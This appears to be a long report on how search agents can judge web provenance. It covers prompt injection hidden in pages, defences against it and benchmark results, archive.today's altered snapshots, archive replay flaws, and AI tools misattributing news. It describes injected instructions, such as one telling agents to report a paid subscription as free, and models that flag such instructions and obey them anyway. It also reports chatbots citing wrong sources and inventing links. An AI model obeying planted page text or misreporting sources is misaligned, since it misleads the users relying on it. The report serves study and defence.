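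A bigger problem is that the four forms don't contain the same words. Most instructions in the whole collection were in headers, comments or other places that text extraction normally skips. If that was also true of the 100 in the test, many of them were missing from the plain text the models received. The 3.9% rate would then underestimate how often a model obeys an instruction it receives. A snapshot can also omit hidden elements, so its lower rate may partly reflect missing instructions. The raw response is the best evidence for the researchers' explanation, because it contained all the instructions and the models still obeyed almost none.

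In six cases, models identified an instruction as malicious but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

### What text extraction throws away

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test by a single practitioner, who published an invented council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI systems. Text extraction removed two of them, one in an HTML comment and one in an image description. The other four came through as ordinary text, including one that had been white on a white background. One of the six was to report a £52 subscription as free. Saxton's agents gave the right price and listed the four remaining instructions as untrusted, but they had to recognise them from the wording alone.

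The discarded structure is also evidence of who wrote what:

| Part of the page | Who usually writes it | What plain-text extraction does |
|---|---|---|
| Header | The operator, or a company that delivers the site | Drops it |
| Comment in the code | The site's developers | Usually drops it |
| Hidden element | The operator, a software add-on or an intruder | Keeps the words but not the fact that they were hidden |
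| Indented quotation | The person quoted | Keeps the words but often loses the indent |
| Reader's comment | The reader | Keeps the words but may lose the boundary and username |

Quotations are easily lost when a web page is converted to plain text. Quotation marks typed by the author usually survive, but a page can also mark a quotation in its code and leave the browser to indent it or add the marks. If Warrender's fifth paragraph quoted the harbour master this way, the harbour master's report of nine stormy days would appear in the plain text as Warrender's own statement, even though nobody had tampered with the page.

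Extraction software could keep these distinctions by labeling each block of text, for example as "hidden", "quotation" or "comment by" followed by a username. Markdown already has notation for quotations and code, but not for hidden text. The labels would still need interpreting, because legitimate pages also hide menus and collapsed answers, and Saxton's page also contained a visible note to AI assistants. Hidden text is also easy to overcount. Khodayari and colleagues treated text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum for accessible design, but mid-grey text on white can fall just below that limit and still be readable.

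Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare page formats in a more controlled way in *BrowseSafe++*. Several of them work at Perplexity, which makes an AI browser. They built 38,675 pairs of pages that differ only in whether they contain an instruction, mostly using instructions from real websites, and checked that each instruction was present in every format. They then asked models which pages contained an instruction.

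A small detector trained for the task had an F1 score of 98.3 on HTML and about 93 on both Markdown and the accessibility tree, a structured outline that browsers produce for screen readers. F1 accounts for both missed instructions and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best general model in the test, scored between 91.3 and 91.6 on all three formats, so keeping the page's structure makes little difference to how well that model spots instructions. Structure could still matter for telling authors apart, which the benchmark doesn't test.

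### Marking fetched text as data

Developers try to separate instructions from information in several ways. With delimiters, software puts a marker before and after the fetched page, and the developer instructs the model to treat everything between the markers as information. The markers have to be hard to imitate, or a page could contain a false end marker. With datamarking, software puts an unusual character between the words of the fetched text to mark the whole passage. With encoding, software converts the text into another form, such as base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model then has to decode the text before using it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to isolate untrusted text.

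Developers also train models on pages with planted instructions and reward them for continuing the user's task. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) suggests that training matters more than warnings. In its tests, two Claude models received four versions of their standing instructions, including one that encouraged them to follow any notice on a page and one that warned that all page content was untrusted. No attack succeeded under any version.

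None of the embedded instructions succeeded, so the warning could not have improved the result. The permissive version is more informative because it could have led the models to follow the instructions, but it didn't. However, the test had only 48 runs across both models and all four versions, too few to rule out a modest effect.

Software outside the model can add protection. Anthropic runs probes that check fetched content for anything resembling an injected instruction before the model acts on it. In its "auto mode", a second system blocks dangerous actions. Saxton uses a simpler rule that stops an agent from writing files, sending messages or running commands for the rest of a task once it has read a web page. This limits the damage even if the model is fooled, but it doesn't protect the answer the agent writes.

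All of these methods distinguish web text from the user's text, but none of them distinguishes one web author from another. If a system puts markers around Warrender's essay, her eight paragraphs and the intruder's one get the same label.

Detectors also raise many false alarms. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged about 14% of clean pages in the BrowseSafe++ test. If eight pages in a million contain an instruction, as in the Common Crawl measurement, a detector with that false-alarm rate would flag roughly 140,000 clean pages for every eight real cases. The small trained detector, with a rate of 1.35% on HTML, would still flag about 13,500. Agents may meet injected pages more often than that, but a flag on its own is still weak evidence against a page.

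### Results for browsing agents

The most recent models rarely follow the instructions in a fixed set of attacks. For its September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested browser agents in 110 environments, with ten attempts in each. Without extra safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) succeeded, across ten environments. In 21 of those 29, the model responding was one of the older Claude models that take over certain requests. With auto mode on, no attempts succeeded.

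Anthropic's testers developed these attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to Fable 5.1. A real attacker could keep revising their attacks. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

Chen and colleagues tested seven models as agents on 1,024 tasks to measure how much revising the instructions increases their success. The original instructions from real websites succeeded on 0.5–4% of tasks, consistent with the low rates that Khodayari's team found. An automated attacker then rewrote each failed instruction, with up to 64 attempts per task. Success rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79–95% for the other five. These figures count a task as a success for the attacker if any attempt worked, so they don't apply to a single visit to a single page. They show that today's low rates depend partly on how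 little effort most site owners put into their instructions.

Their results also show that changing what an agent reports is easier than changing what it does. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 41% of tasks when the goal was only to alter the answer, compared with 8% when the goal was an action such as changing a file or sending a message. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81% and 29%. A safeguard that checks for dangerous actions would miss the altered answers, including false statements about who wrote something.

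Recognising an instruction doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it either. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an instruction, the same model had flagged the page when the researchers separately asked it to look for instructions.

Figures from different tests are hard to compare. In *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs according to an AI judge but 15.4% according to a rule-based check, and some of the models tested were old. Companies also differ in how much they publish. VentureBeat found in 2026 that Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of use and OpenAI for one, while Google published none for its Gemini 3 models.

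OpenAI and Google both regard prompt injection as an open problem. The Decoder reports that no browser attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios, but adds that OpenAI had admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

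### Ignoring every instruction and crediting the wrong person

Even a complete solution to prompt injection would not prevent the Warrender error. Anthropic measures robustness by how often an attacker can get the model to follow an injected instruction. The false paragraph about the ferry contains no instruction, and neither does a persuasive comment on Reddit. An agent could resist every attack in the benchmark and still report that Warrender wants the council to let the ferry go.

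Suppose that the intruder had made two changes to the essay. One is the false paragraph. The other is a hidden line that tells AI systems to report Warrender's change of mind. An agent could respond in at least three ways:

| What the agent does | Result in an injection test | Credit to Warrender |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the hidden line | Fails | Wrong |
| Ignores the hidden line and quotes the false paragraph as Warrender's | Passes | Wrong |
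| Ignores the hidden line and reports that the paragraph's origin is in doubt | Passes | Correct |

A filter that silently deletes the hidden line makes the middle outcome more likely, because it removes the best clue that someone has tampered with the page. Warrender could have stated her own opinion openly, so she had no need to hide an instruction about it. The hidden line therefore suggests that somebody else has edited the page and may also have written the visible paragraph that makes the same point. A hidden copyright warning would not suggest tampering.

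An agent should refuse an instruction written into a page for AI readers, but record where it was, whether people could see it and whom it would benefit. It could then write, "A paragraph in Ilse Warrender's essay supports ending the ferry, but the page also contains hidden instructions for AI systems to report the same thing, so someone else may have written both."

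## An archive that altered its own snapshots

One of the best ways to find tampering is to compare a page with an older copy, usually from a web archive. In February 2026, Wikipedia editors discovered that archive.today, one of the most widely used archives, had altered some of its snapshots, which readers generally assume stay unchanged. Michael Nelson, who studies web archives at Old Dominion University, calls this the first known case of a major web archive changing its contents deliberately and maliciously (*The Disintegration Loops*, 2026).

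### The attack script and the ban

Archive.today is an anonymously run site that saves web pages at users' request. Many people use it to read paywalled articles, and AI chatbots have also fetched articles through it. In August 2023, Finnish blogger Jani Patokallio published an investigation into who ran the site and who funded it.

In January 2026, people noticed a hidden script on the site's CAPTCHA page, where visitors prove that they are human. According to *Archive.today*, a report by the German technology news site heise online, the script made each visitor's browser send a request to Patokallio's blog every 300 milliseconds. This is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, meant to overload a site with requests from many computers.

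An editor raised the script on English Wikipedia on 5 February, and a formal discussion about archive.today began on 7 February. Mitchsavl explains in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, published in Wikipedia's community newspaper, that the stakes were high because Wikipedia linked to the archive almost 690,000 times and many of the sources had no other archived copy.

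On 18 February, evidence emerged that the operator had altered archived pages, inserting Patokallio's name in place of an alias the operator had used. The discussion closed on 20 February with a consensus to stop using archive.today, remove the existing links and eventually block new ones. According to TechRadar's *Wikipedia blacklists Archive.today after alleged DDoS attack*, Wikipedia had also banned the site in 2013, then reinstated it in 2016.

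### How editors showed the change

One of the altered snapshots was of a 2012 blog post that archive.today had saved in May 2021. The page had a comment box labelled "Comment as:", followed by the alias. The alias probably came from an account that archive.today had used to open the page, not from the blog's author. In February 2026, Patokallio's name appeared there instead.

An editor used Megalodon, another archive, to save the page as archive.today was then displaying it. Archive.today later restored the alias, so its snapshot no longer shows the alteration. Megalodon's copy, dated 19 February, still contains Patokallio's name. Another editor used a third archive, Ghostarchive, to save a page of Google results that showed the alias restored.

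Archives are bad at copying each other. Megalodon displayed its copy so small that Nelson had to search the page's code to find the name. In 2018, Nelson saved a tweet in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The next year, Nelson saved that copy in archive.today, the archive.today copy in Perma.cc, and the Perma.cc copy back in the Wayback Machine, losing information at each step.

Megalodon's copy of the archive.today page shows only what archive.today displayed on 19 February 2026. It can't show what the blog contained in 2012 or 2021, because Megalodon never accessed the blog.

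### Whether one alteration ends trust in an archive

Mitchsavl, who argued for the ban in the comments under the article, wrote that an operator who would alter snapshots over a personal dispute might use an automated tool to alter many more. Wikipedia's readers have to trust an archived copy most when no other copy of the page remains.

An editor, VampaVampa, objected that the evidence came from a single dispute in unusual circumstances, and that the discussion closed "just over seven hours" after the report of tampering. That figure doesn't fit the published dates. At least a full day separates 18 February from 20 February, and Megalodon's copy is timestamped 15:09 on the 19th. VampaVampa may have been counting from a later report. Editors had also been discussing the site for almost two weeks, and in the decision TechRadar quotes, they cited both the attack through visitors' computers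 and the altered pages.

The loss of sources is a stronger objection. *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDoS attack*, a report by the technology site Tom's Hardware, gives an estimate that 15% of the links were irreplaceable. That would be roughly 100,000 links.

Nobody has shown how many snapshots the operator changed. The documented changes involve one name and a private quarrel, so an unrelated snapshot, such as a weather report, is probably intact. But outsiders can do little to check this. Archive Team's *Archive.today*, a page by volunteers who preserve websites, says the archive keeps a fixed version of each page and discards the original source code. The archive's CAPTCHA has also kept the Wayback Machine from copying it since 2016.

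A search agent can judge each page separately, unlike Wikipedia, which needed one rule for hundreds of thousands of links. If another archive has the same passage, the agent can cite that copy. If it finds only archive.today's copy, it can still use the text and add, "The only copy found is at archive.today, which altered some of its snapshots in 2026." It should be much more cautious if the passage is about the archive's operator or Patokallio.

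Since the ban, French Wikipedia has also blocked new links. An administrator declined to block them on every Wikimedia project without a wider discussion. Russia blocked archive.today in March 2026 and Spain did so in August, so agents in some countries may not be able to open its snapshots. In April, Archive Team found that its lists of snapshots for the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal were missing.

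Other archives are also losing access to news. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that the local outlets followed major publishers, including the New York Times and the Guardian, in blocking the archive. It says the major publishers feared that AI companies would take articles from the archive for training. An agent will therefore find fewer independent copies of recent articles to compare.

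### How an archive replays a page

A snapshot can also be wrong when nobody has acted in bad faith. Most archives store a page as a collection of files and reassemble it for each visitor, which they call replay. Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, describe the process:

1. A crawler downloads the page's HTML, then the images, style sheets and scripts that the page needs. It may collect some of these minutes or years apart.
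2. When somebody opens the snapshot, the archive's software changes the links in the HTML so that they lead to the archive's copies. It usually adds a banner with the capture date.
3. The visitor's browser requests each part. If the archive has no copy from the right moment, it supplies the closest one in time.
4. The browser runs the page's scripts, which may add text or request more files.

One archived NASA page about carbon dioxide consisted of 224 files, including 201 images. The banner gives the date of the HTML, but the other files can have different dates. Suppose an archive saved the text of the Port Ansel ferry's timetable page in January 2024 and the picture of its fares in June 2025. The replayed page would show the old timetable beside the new fares, although the live page never showed them together.

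On many newer sites, the HTML is almost empty, and a script fetches the article as a separate data file, often in JSON format. *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (2023) examines replay problems on such pages. An agent reading one can have the right date for the HTML but the wrong date for the article. A script may also contact the live web during replay and load current content into an old page.

Missing files can also cause errors in replay, including mismatched dates, according to *Caching HTTP 404 Responses Eliminates Unnecessary Archival Replay Requests* (2022). Even when every file is present, new replay software can change the result. Nelson found that Perma.cc displayed a page saved in 2019 differently in 2026, and attributed the change to improvements in the software.

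A snapshot can therefore differ between two visits even if nobody tampered with it. But a software change is a poor explanation for the archive.today case, because it wouldn't replace an alias with the name of someone the operator was attacking.

An agent that needs only the text can avoid some of these errors by retrieving the raw version of a page. Many archives offer one, without the banner or the changed links. It is usually closer to what the crawler received, although Aturban and colleagues found that archives sometimes modify raw versions too.

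### The 2017 study of the Wayback Machine

Outsiders can exploit the same weaknesses to change what an old snapshot displays. Lerner, Kohno and Roesner, in *Rewriting History*, demonstrated this on the Wayback Machine in 2017. In an example from University of Washington Security Lab's *Rewriting History* (2017), a 2011 snapshot temporarily displayed content from 2017. The team found three main weaknesses:

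- A script in the snapshot requests a file from the live web. Whoever controls that address today can decide what the visitor sees.
- A page contains a frame from another company, such as an advertisement. On the live web, browsers stop the frame from changing the rest of the page. In an archive, both come from the archive's own address, so that protection no longer works.
- The archive never saved one of the page's files. Whoever controls the file's address can publish something there years later and have the archive save it, and replay will then insert it into the old page.

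None of these methods changes the HTML that the archive stored, so an investigator can often detect them by listing every file the replayed page uses, with its address and capture date. A script dated 2017 in a page from 2011 would deserve a closer look, as would any file from outside the archive. This check wouldn't have helped with archive.today, whose operator controlled the stored copy.

The Internet Archive responded by sending browsers a list of the addresses from which a snapshot may load files. This blocks many requests to the live web, but Aturban and colleagues reported in 2023 that some could still get through.

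More recently, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier stage, when the archive first saves the page. In *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, they show that site owners can control how archives record their pages, for example by recognising an archive's crawler. A snapshot is therefore evidence of what the server sent to the archive. People may have seen something else at the same time, as with the cloaked pages that AI visitors receive.

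### Dating the change to Warrender's essay

An agent can use snapshots to work out when a passage changed:

1. Get a list of the page's snapshots from several archives. Most public archives support a standard called Memento, under which such a list is a TimeMap. A free program, MemGator, can combine lists from several archives. The Los Alamos National Laboratory, which ran a similar service, closed its Memento project in September 2025.
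2. Remove any snapshot that one archive made from another archive's copy, since it isn't independent evidence about the original page.
3. Extract the passage from each remaining snapshot, from the raw version if there is one. If a script supplied the text, use the capture date of the file that contains it.
4. Find the last snapshot with the old wording and the first with the new wording. The change happened between them.

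Suppose that three archives, here called A, B and C, saved Ilse Warrender's essay five times:

| Capture date | Archive | Sixth paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2024 | A | Describes the winter passengers |
| 9 January 2026 | B | Describes the winter passengers |
| 2 March 2026 | A | Describes the winter passengers |
| 17 March 2026 | C | Supports ending the ferry |
| 5 April 2026 | B | Supports ending the ferry |

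The replacement happened between 2 and 17 March 2026, a period of 15 days. If the agent had reason to distrust archive A, it could leave out A's snapshots. The last reliable copy of the old paragraph would then be from 9 January, and the period would grow to 67 days. The agent could still conclude that somebody replaced the paragraph, because B has both versions and C has the new one.

This method can miss a short-lived change. If an intruder had altered the essay in June 2025 and Warrender had repaired it a week later, all five snapshots would look the same as they do in the table. Two matching snapshots show that the wording was the same on both dates, but they don't prove that it stayed the same in the months between.

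The agent can now say roughly when the paragraph changed, but not who changed it. It could write, "Archived copies of Ilse Warrender's essay up to 2 March 2026 defend the ferry throughout. By 17 March, a paragraph supporting the ferry's closure had replaced an earlier one. It is unclear whether Warrender wrote the new paragraph." This is more useful than a general warning that the page may be unreliable, because a reader can compare the two snapshots.

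### Hashes and trusted timestamps

Comparing texts works only if the archives have kept their copies unchanged. A hash of a snapshot, computed soon after the capture, can help check this, just as a hash helps an owner monitor a live page.

*Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017) describes a mock archive called "Michael's Evil Wayback", which saves a NASA page about carbon dioxide in July 2017 and displays an altered version of the same snapshot that October. A hash computed in July would have exposed the alteration. Whoever computes the hash needs to store it outside the archive, because an operator who can change the snapshot can also change a hash stored with it.

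In *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019), Aturban, Alam and colleagues proposed storing the hashes in other archives. Their software computes hashes of a snapshot's HTML and some of its headers, publishes them in a small file and has several archives save that file. An operator would have to change the hashes in all those archives to falsify the snapshot without detection.

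Changed hashes are an unreliable sign of tampering because an archive can replay the same snapshot differently from one visit to the next. In a 2023 study, Aturban and colleagues downloaded each of 16,627 snapshots from 17 archives 39 times over 442 days. They computed one hash for each complete page, including images and scripts, and 88.45% of the snapshots produced more than one hash. A monitor that treated every new hash as tampering would have raised a false alarm on most of these pages.

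Hashing only the main text should give more consistent results, since banners and images would no longer affect the hash. But everyone would have to extract the text in exactly the same way, because one extra space produces a different hash. An agent that already has two full copies should compare their words directly, which also shows what changed.

A trusted timestamp adds a date that the person who made the hash can't falsify. OriginStamp, a timestamping service, combines the hashes users send it each day into a single hash and records it in a Bitcoin transaction. Thousands of computers keep copies of Bitcoin's transaction history, so backdating an entry is impractical. If a text matches a hash recorded on 2 March, the text existed by that date.

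The timestamp can't show when the text was written, who wrote it, or whether somebody altered it before it was timestamped. If a careful librarian had timestamped Warrender's essay on 17 March 2026, the timestamp would be valid, but it would apply to the intruder's version. A signature that Warrender made at publication would instead tie the original wording to Warrender's key.

In 2018, the television host Joy-Ann Reid claimed that someone had fabricated old posts by compromising her blog, the Internet Archive's copies of it, or both. The archive denied that anyone had hacked its copies. Independent hashes from the time of capture could have shown whether those copies had changed, but not whether someone had hacked the blog, because the archive would have saved any post an intruder had already planted there.

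### Corrections, unmarked edits and tampering

Most changes between two snapshots are ordinary edits. News sites update stories through the day, and authors fix mistakes. A definition from the PREMIS Working Group, which sets standards for digital preservation, is useful here. It describes the purpose of checks such as hashes as finding whether something has changed in an "undocumented or unauthorized way". These are separate conditions, as some possible edits to Warrender's essay show:

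| Edit | Did the author agree to it? | Does the page disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warrender corrects the first sailing from 1921 to 1912 and adds a note | Yes | Yes |
| Warrender makes the same correction without a note | Yes | No |
| An intruder replaces the sixth paragraph | No | No |
| An intruder replaces it and adds "Updated by the author" | No | Yes, but falsely |

Using snapshots, a reader can usually answer the question in the last column, but can't directly answer the one about consent. A missing note is weak evidence of an intrusion because many honest authors never add one. A note doesn't prove consent, since anyone who can edit the essay can write one.

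The content of an edit also gives some clues. A correction normally changes a detail without changing the argument, and an agent can often confirm the new detail elsewhere. If Warrender had changed sides, the title "Keep the Ferry" and the other eight paragraphs would probably have needed changes too. An edit that reverses an author's position in one paragraph and leaves the rest unchanged is suspicious, though a hurried author could have made it.

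Later snapshots can also help. If the old paragraph returns in May with a note from Warrender about a break-in, the question is settled. If it returns without a note, somebody with access to the site rejected the change, which makes an intruder more likely. If the new paragraph stays for years while Warrender keeps publishing on the site, it is more likely that Warrender wrote it, because Warrender has had many chances to notice it.

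When a publisher hosts someone else's work, the publisher's own staff may alter it. Suppose the essay had appeared in Port Ansel's newspaper and an editor there had cut a sentence criticising the council. This is routine editing if Warrender agreed to the cut, but otherwise the page is tampered under the definition used here, even though the newspaper had the technical right to edit it. An agent that finds the cut can rarely tell whether Warrender agreed, so it should describe the versions: "The essay, as archived on the day of publication, included a sentence criticising the council. The newspaper's current version omits that sentence and has no correction note."

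## Copied articles and cloned sites

Much of what people publish online also appears at addresses they don't control. News sites republish one another's articles under licence, other sites copy them without asking, and some people clone the entire website of a newspaper or shop. A search agent that finds a copy of Ilse Warrender's essay could credit the wrong organization or repeat a change that the copier made. On a clone of a newspaper's site, it could quote an article that the newspaper never published.

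### The Tow Center's test of eight search tools

In February 2025, the Tow Center at Columbia University's journalism school tested how well AI search tools identify the source of a news article. The Columbia Journalism Review reported the results that March in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

The researchers chose 20 publishers, picked ten articles from each at random, and copied an excerpt from every article. They gave each excerpt to eight tools and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results.

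The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

The wrong answers include three different errors, and an agent needs a different check for each.

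- **Wrong source.** DeepSeek credited 115 of its 200 excerpts to the wrong source. An agent can catch this error by opening the cited page and searching for the excerpt, which won't be there.
- **A copy in place of the original.** Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions of three of the ten Texas Tribune articles, although Perplexity had a partnership with the Tribune. The free version cited an unofficial copy of one. Searching the page for the excerpt doesn't help here, because a copy contains the same words.
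- **Invented link.** For Grok 3, 154 citations led to error pages, some of them in answers that had identified the article correctly. Opening the link exposes the problem, but an error page can also mean that the publisher has deleted a real article.

CJR gives these counts only for individual tools, and one answer can contain more than one error, so the 60% can't be divided into shares for each kind of error.

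The team asked each question only once, and the tools it tested are now almost two years old. The researchers acknowledge that few people paste an excerpt into a chatbot and ask where it came from, but an agent has to do much the same thing to credit a passage correctly.

### The EBU and BBC study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested more ordinary questions for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and journalists rated the answers.

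The study found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the 2,709 answers to its shared questions. It covered more than 3,000 responses in all, but this figure leaves out those on local topics. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 18%.

In 54% of its answers, Gemini made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to CBC News" without a link to CBC News. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. The wording of the questions may partly explain this, because each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The EBU team suspects that Gemini satisfied this request by mentioning the broadcaster's name. People who don't include such a request may see fewer of these claims.

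The 31% covers missing links, links to pages that don't support the claim, and false credits, so it doesn't measure how often assistants cite copies. A companion guide, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), includes one such case. Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" when it cited the Belgian broadcaster for articles that came almost entirely from news agencies. The articles had a joint byline, "RTBF with AFP", so the right credit was on the page.

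Invented links can also harm a publisher. In the study, several assistants gave addresses on the site of NRK, the Norwegian broadcaster, for articles that had never existed. NRK pointed out that on a divisive topic, readers might think it had removed its coverage without explanation.

### Later tests

The BBC had run an earlier round of its own, so its part of the new study partly repeats that work. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The organisers said they were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis in the EBU's announcement of the results, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025).

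Tests from 2026 have different designs, so they can't show whether the 60% or the 31% has fallen. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories in February 2026, but they were studying factual accuracy. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, looked more closely at credit by asking small, cheap models from four companies about the subjects of 140 recent Canadian articles, with web search on. Of the 560 answers, 52% linked to a Canadian news site and 28% named one in the text. Only 1–16% of answers, depending on the model, named the outlet that had published the chosen article.

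The rate at which models named the outlet rose to 74–97% when the question mentioned it and asked for sources. Bridgman and Owen conclude that good attribution is already technically possible. But a model can repeat a name from the question without checking who wrote the material, as Gemini seems to have done in the EBU study. The high rates are therefore weak evidence that the models can identify a source.

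Bridgman and Owen's results also suggest that models often read a version of an article other than the original. The models' answers covered the distinctive reporting in paywalled articles almost as often as in free ones (64% and 70%). They attribute this mostly to free versions of the same stories on other sites, though some models also cited paywalled pages.

### Four kinds of copy

| Kind | Does the publisher agree to it? | What happens to the text |
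|---|---|---|
| Licensed syndicated copy, such as a USA Today article on Yahoo News | Yes | Usually unchanged, though the host may rewrite the headline or cut the end |
| Mirror, a duplicate of a whole site or collection at another address | Usually | Unchanged, but possibly out of date |
| Scraped copy, which software takes from the original page | No | Mostly unchanged, often with the byline or links missing |
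| Altered copy | No | The copier changes what the article claims and may keep the author's name |

A licensed copy is good evidence of what the author wrote, and the agent only has to credit it correctly, as in "USA Today reports, in an article republished by Yahoo News". A recent mirror is equally good evidence. It may exist because a government blocks the original, and could then be the only version some readers can open.

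A scraped copy may match the original word for word, but its operator, who may be hard to identify, hasn't promised to keep it that way. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that many of the sites AI search tools cite most are platforms where ordinary account holders can publish. Any account holder could paste in someone else's article, so the platform's name doesn't show where the text came from. The study recommends checking a cited page's provenance and how it came to be published.

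An altered copy of Warrender's essay would be a tampered page even if Warrender's own site were intact. Warrender might not know the copy existed and couldn't repair it.

It would be useful to know whether models tend to cite a copy instead of the original. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) studied a related question in *CITECHOICE*, which tests which of two pages a model cites when both support the same fact. They recorded the searches of a GPT-5.4 agent, rewrote one page of each pair either as plain paragraphs or with headings and lists, and had the model write its answer again. The version with headings and lists received half a citation more per answer, on average, than the plain one.

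A scraper with a tidy layout might therefore attract extra citations. But the other page in the pair lost almost no citations, and the effect on whether a page was cited at all was too small to be certain. Selvam and Ghosh also excluded duplicates and syndicated copies, so competition between an article and its copy remains untested.

### Clues to the original

When an agent finds the same article at several addresses, it can look for signs of which came first.

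A canonical link is a line in a page's code that gives the preferred address for its content. If a copy's canonical link points to another site, that site probably has the original. The clue is much weaker when the link points to the page itself, because publishing software adds such links automatically and a scraper's software can too. Text extraction usually drops the line, so the agent has to read the code.

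A byline can name a writer who works for another organisation, and an agency credit such as "with AFP" means that at least some of the text came from elsewhere. The agent usually can't tell which sentences came from the agency when the credit is joint, so it should repeat the credit in full. Scrapers often delete bylines and credits or insert a name of their own.

The date on a page is easy to falsify, so the date when someone else first saw the page is better evidence. An archive's earliest snapshot proves that the page existed by then, but not that it was new. Archives and search engines visit large sites far more often than small ones, so a big news portal's copy of Warrender's essay could be archived the day it was posted, three weeks before the first snapshot of Warrender's own page.

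Links back to the original are often the quickest clue. A licensed copy may end with a line such as "This article first appeared in the Texas Tribune". A careless scraper leaves the author's internal links in place, so "as I wrote last month" still leads to Warrender's site. Someone who wants to pass off a copy as the original can remove both the credit line and the links.

None of the canonical link, the byline or the earliest snapshot is enough on its own to establish where an article originated, but they fail for different reasons. If all three lead to the same site, the agent can be fairly confident about the origin.

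### Measuring how similar two pages are

An agent has to recognise that pages are copies before it can compare them. A hash matches only identical texts, so near-duplicate detection measures how much wording two pages share.

The usual method compares overlapping word sequences, as Parallax does to detect cloaking. In sequences of three, "the council voted to keep the ferry" gives "the council voted", "council voted to", "voted to keep", "to keep the" and "keep the ferry". The software then calculates the Jaccard similarity:

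J(A, B) = sequences in both texts ÷ different sequences in the two texts together

The result is 1 if the texts have exactly the same sequences and 0 if they share none.

Suppose Port Ansel's newspaper publishes a 1,000-word article containing that sentence, and a copier changes "keep" to "close". A text of 1,000 words has 998 three-word sequences. If they are all different, the change affects the three that contain the word and leaves the other 995 the same. Each version has three sequences that the other lacks, so there are 995 + 3 + 3 = 1,001 different sequences across the two versions. The similarity is 995 ÷ 1,001, or 0.994.

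Any sensible threshold would identify these pages as copies of the same article. But the score gives no hint that they report opposite decisions by the council. Other changes to the same article can produce more misleading scores:

| Change to the copy | Calculation | Similarity | Does the meaning change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" inserted once | 996 ÷ 1,001 | 0.995 | Yes |
| One word replaced | 995 ÷ 1,001 | 0.994 | Yes, if "keep" becomes "close" |
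| American spelling for 20 scattered words | 938 ÷ 1,058 | 0.887 | No |
| 500 words of menus and advertisements added | 998 ÷ 1,498 | 0.666 | No |

The two dangerous copies look more like the original than the two harmless ones do, so an agent that trusted the most similar copy would choose a dangerous one.

Large search systems can miss a small change because they compare short summaries of pages to save time. In MinHash, which Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s, software uses a hash function to turn every sequence on a page into a number and keeps only the smallest. It repeats this with many hash functions. For each function, the smallest number across both pages is equally likely to come from any of their sequences, and the pages' minimums match only if that sequence is in both. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity.

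With 200 functions, the chance that the article and its altered copy match on every one is 0.994 to the power of 200, or about 30%. If they do, the software would estimate their similarity as exactly 1.

### Comparing the copies word by word

When the score is high, software should therefore line up the two texts in order, match as many words as it can, and list the rest. For the newspaper article, the list would contain only "keep" from one version and "close" from the other. A language model can then pick out the differences that affect a claim, as in the check for cloaked pages.

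The comparison shows that the versions differ, but not which one was altered. Suppose a copy of Warrender's essay dates the ferry's first sailing to 1921, and Warrender's own page dates it to 1912. The copier may have changed the date, but it is more likely that Warrender corrected a mistake after the essay was copied. Snapshots of Warrender's page from around the time of copying would show which happened.

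A copy can be more accurate than the page it came from. If a scraper copied Warrender's essay in 2025, its version still has the real sixth paragraph. An agent that compared it with Warrender's site would discover that a paragraph had changed, even without an archive. This evidence is weaker than a snapshot because the scraper's operator could have made up that paragraph. Several copies on unrelated sites would be stronger evidence, if the sites didn't copy from each other.

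### Cloned shops in ChatGPT's results

A clone site copies an organisation's identity, so comparing articles may not expose it. In June 2026, news reports described links to fake shops in ChatGPT's answers. According to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026), someone who asked for Russell & Bromley handbags could get a list of styles and prices with links to imitations of the British retailer's site. The imitations offered discounts of up to 80%, took payment and sent nothing. Other fake shops copied Dunelm, a home furnishings retailer.

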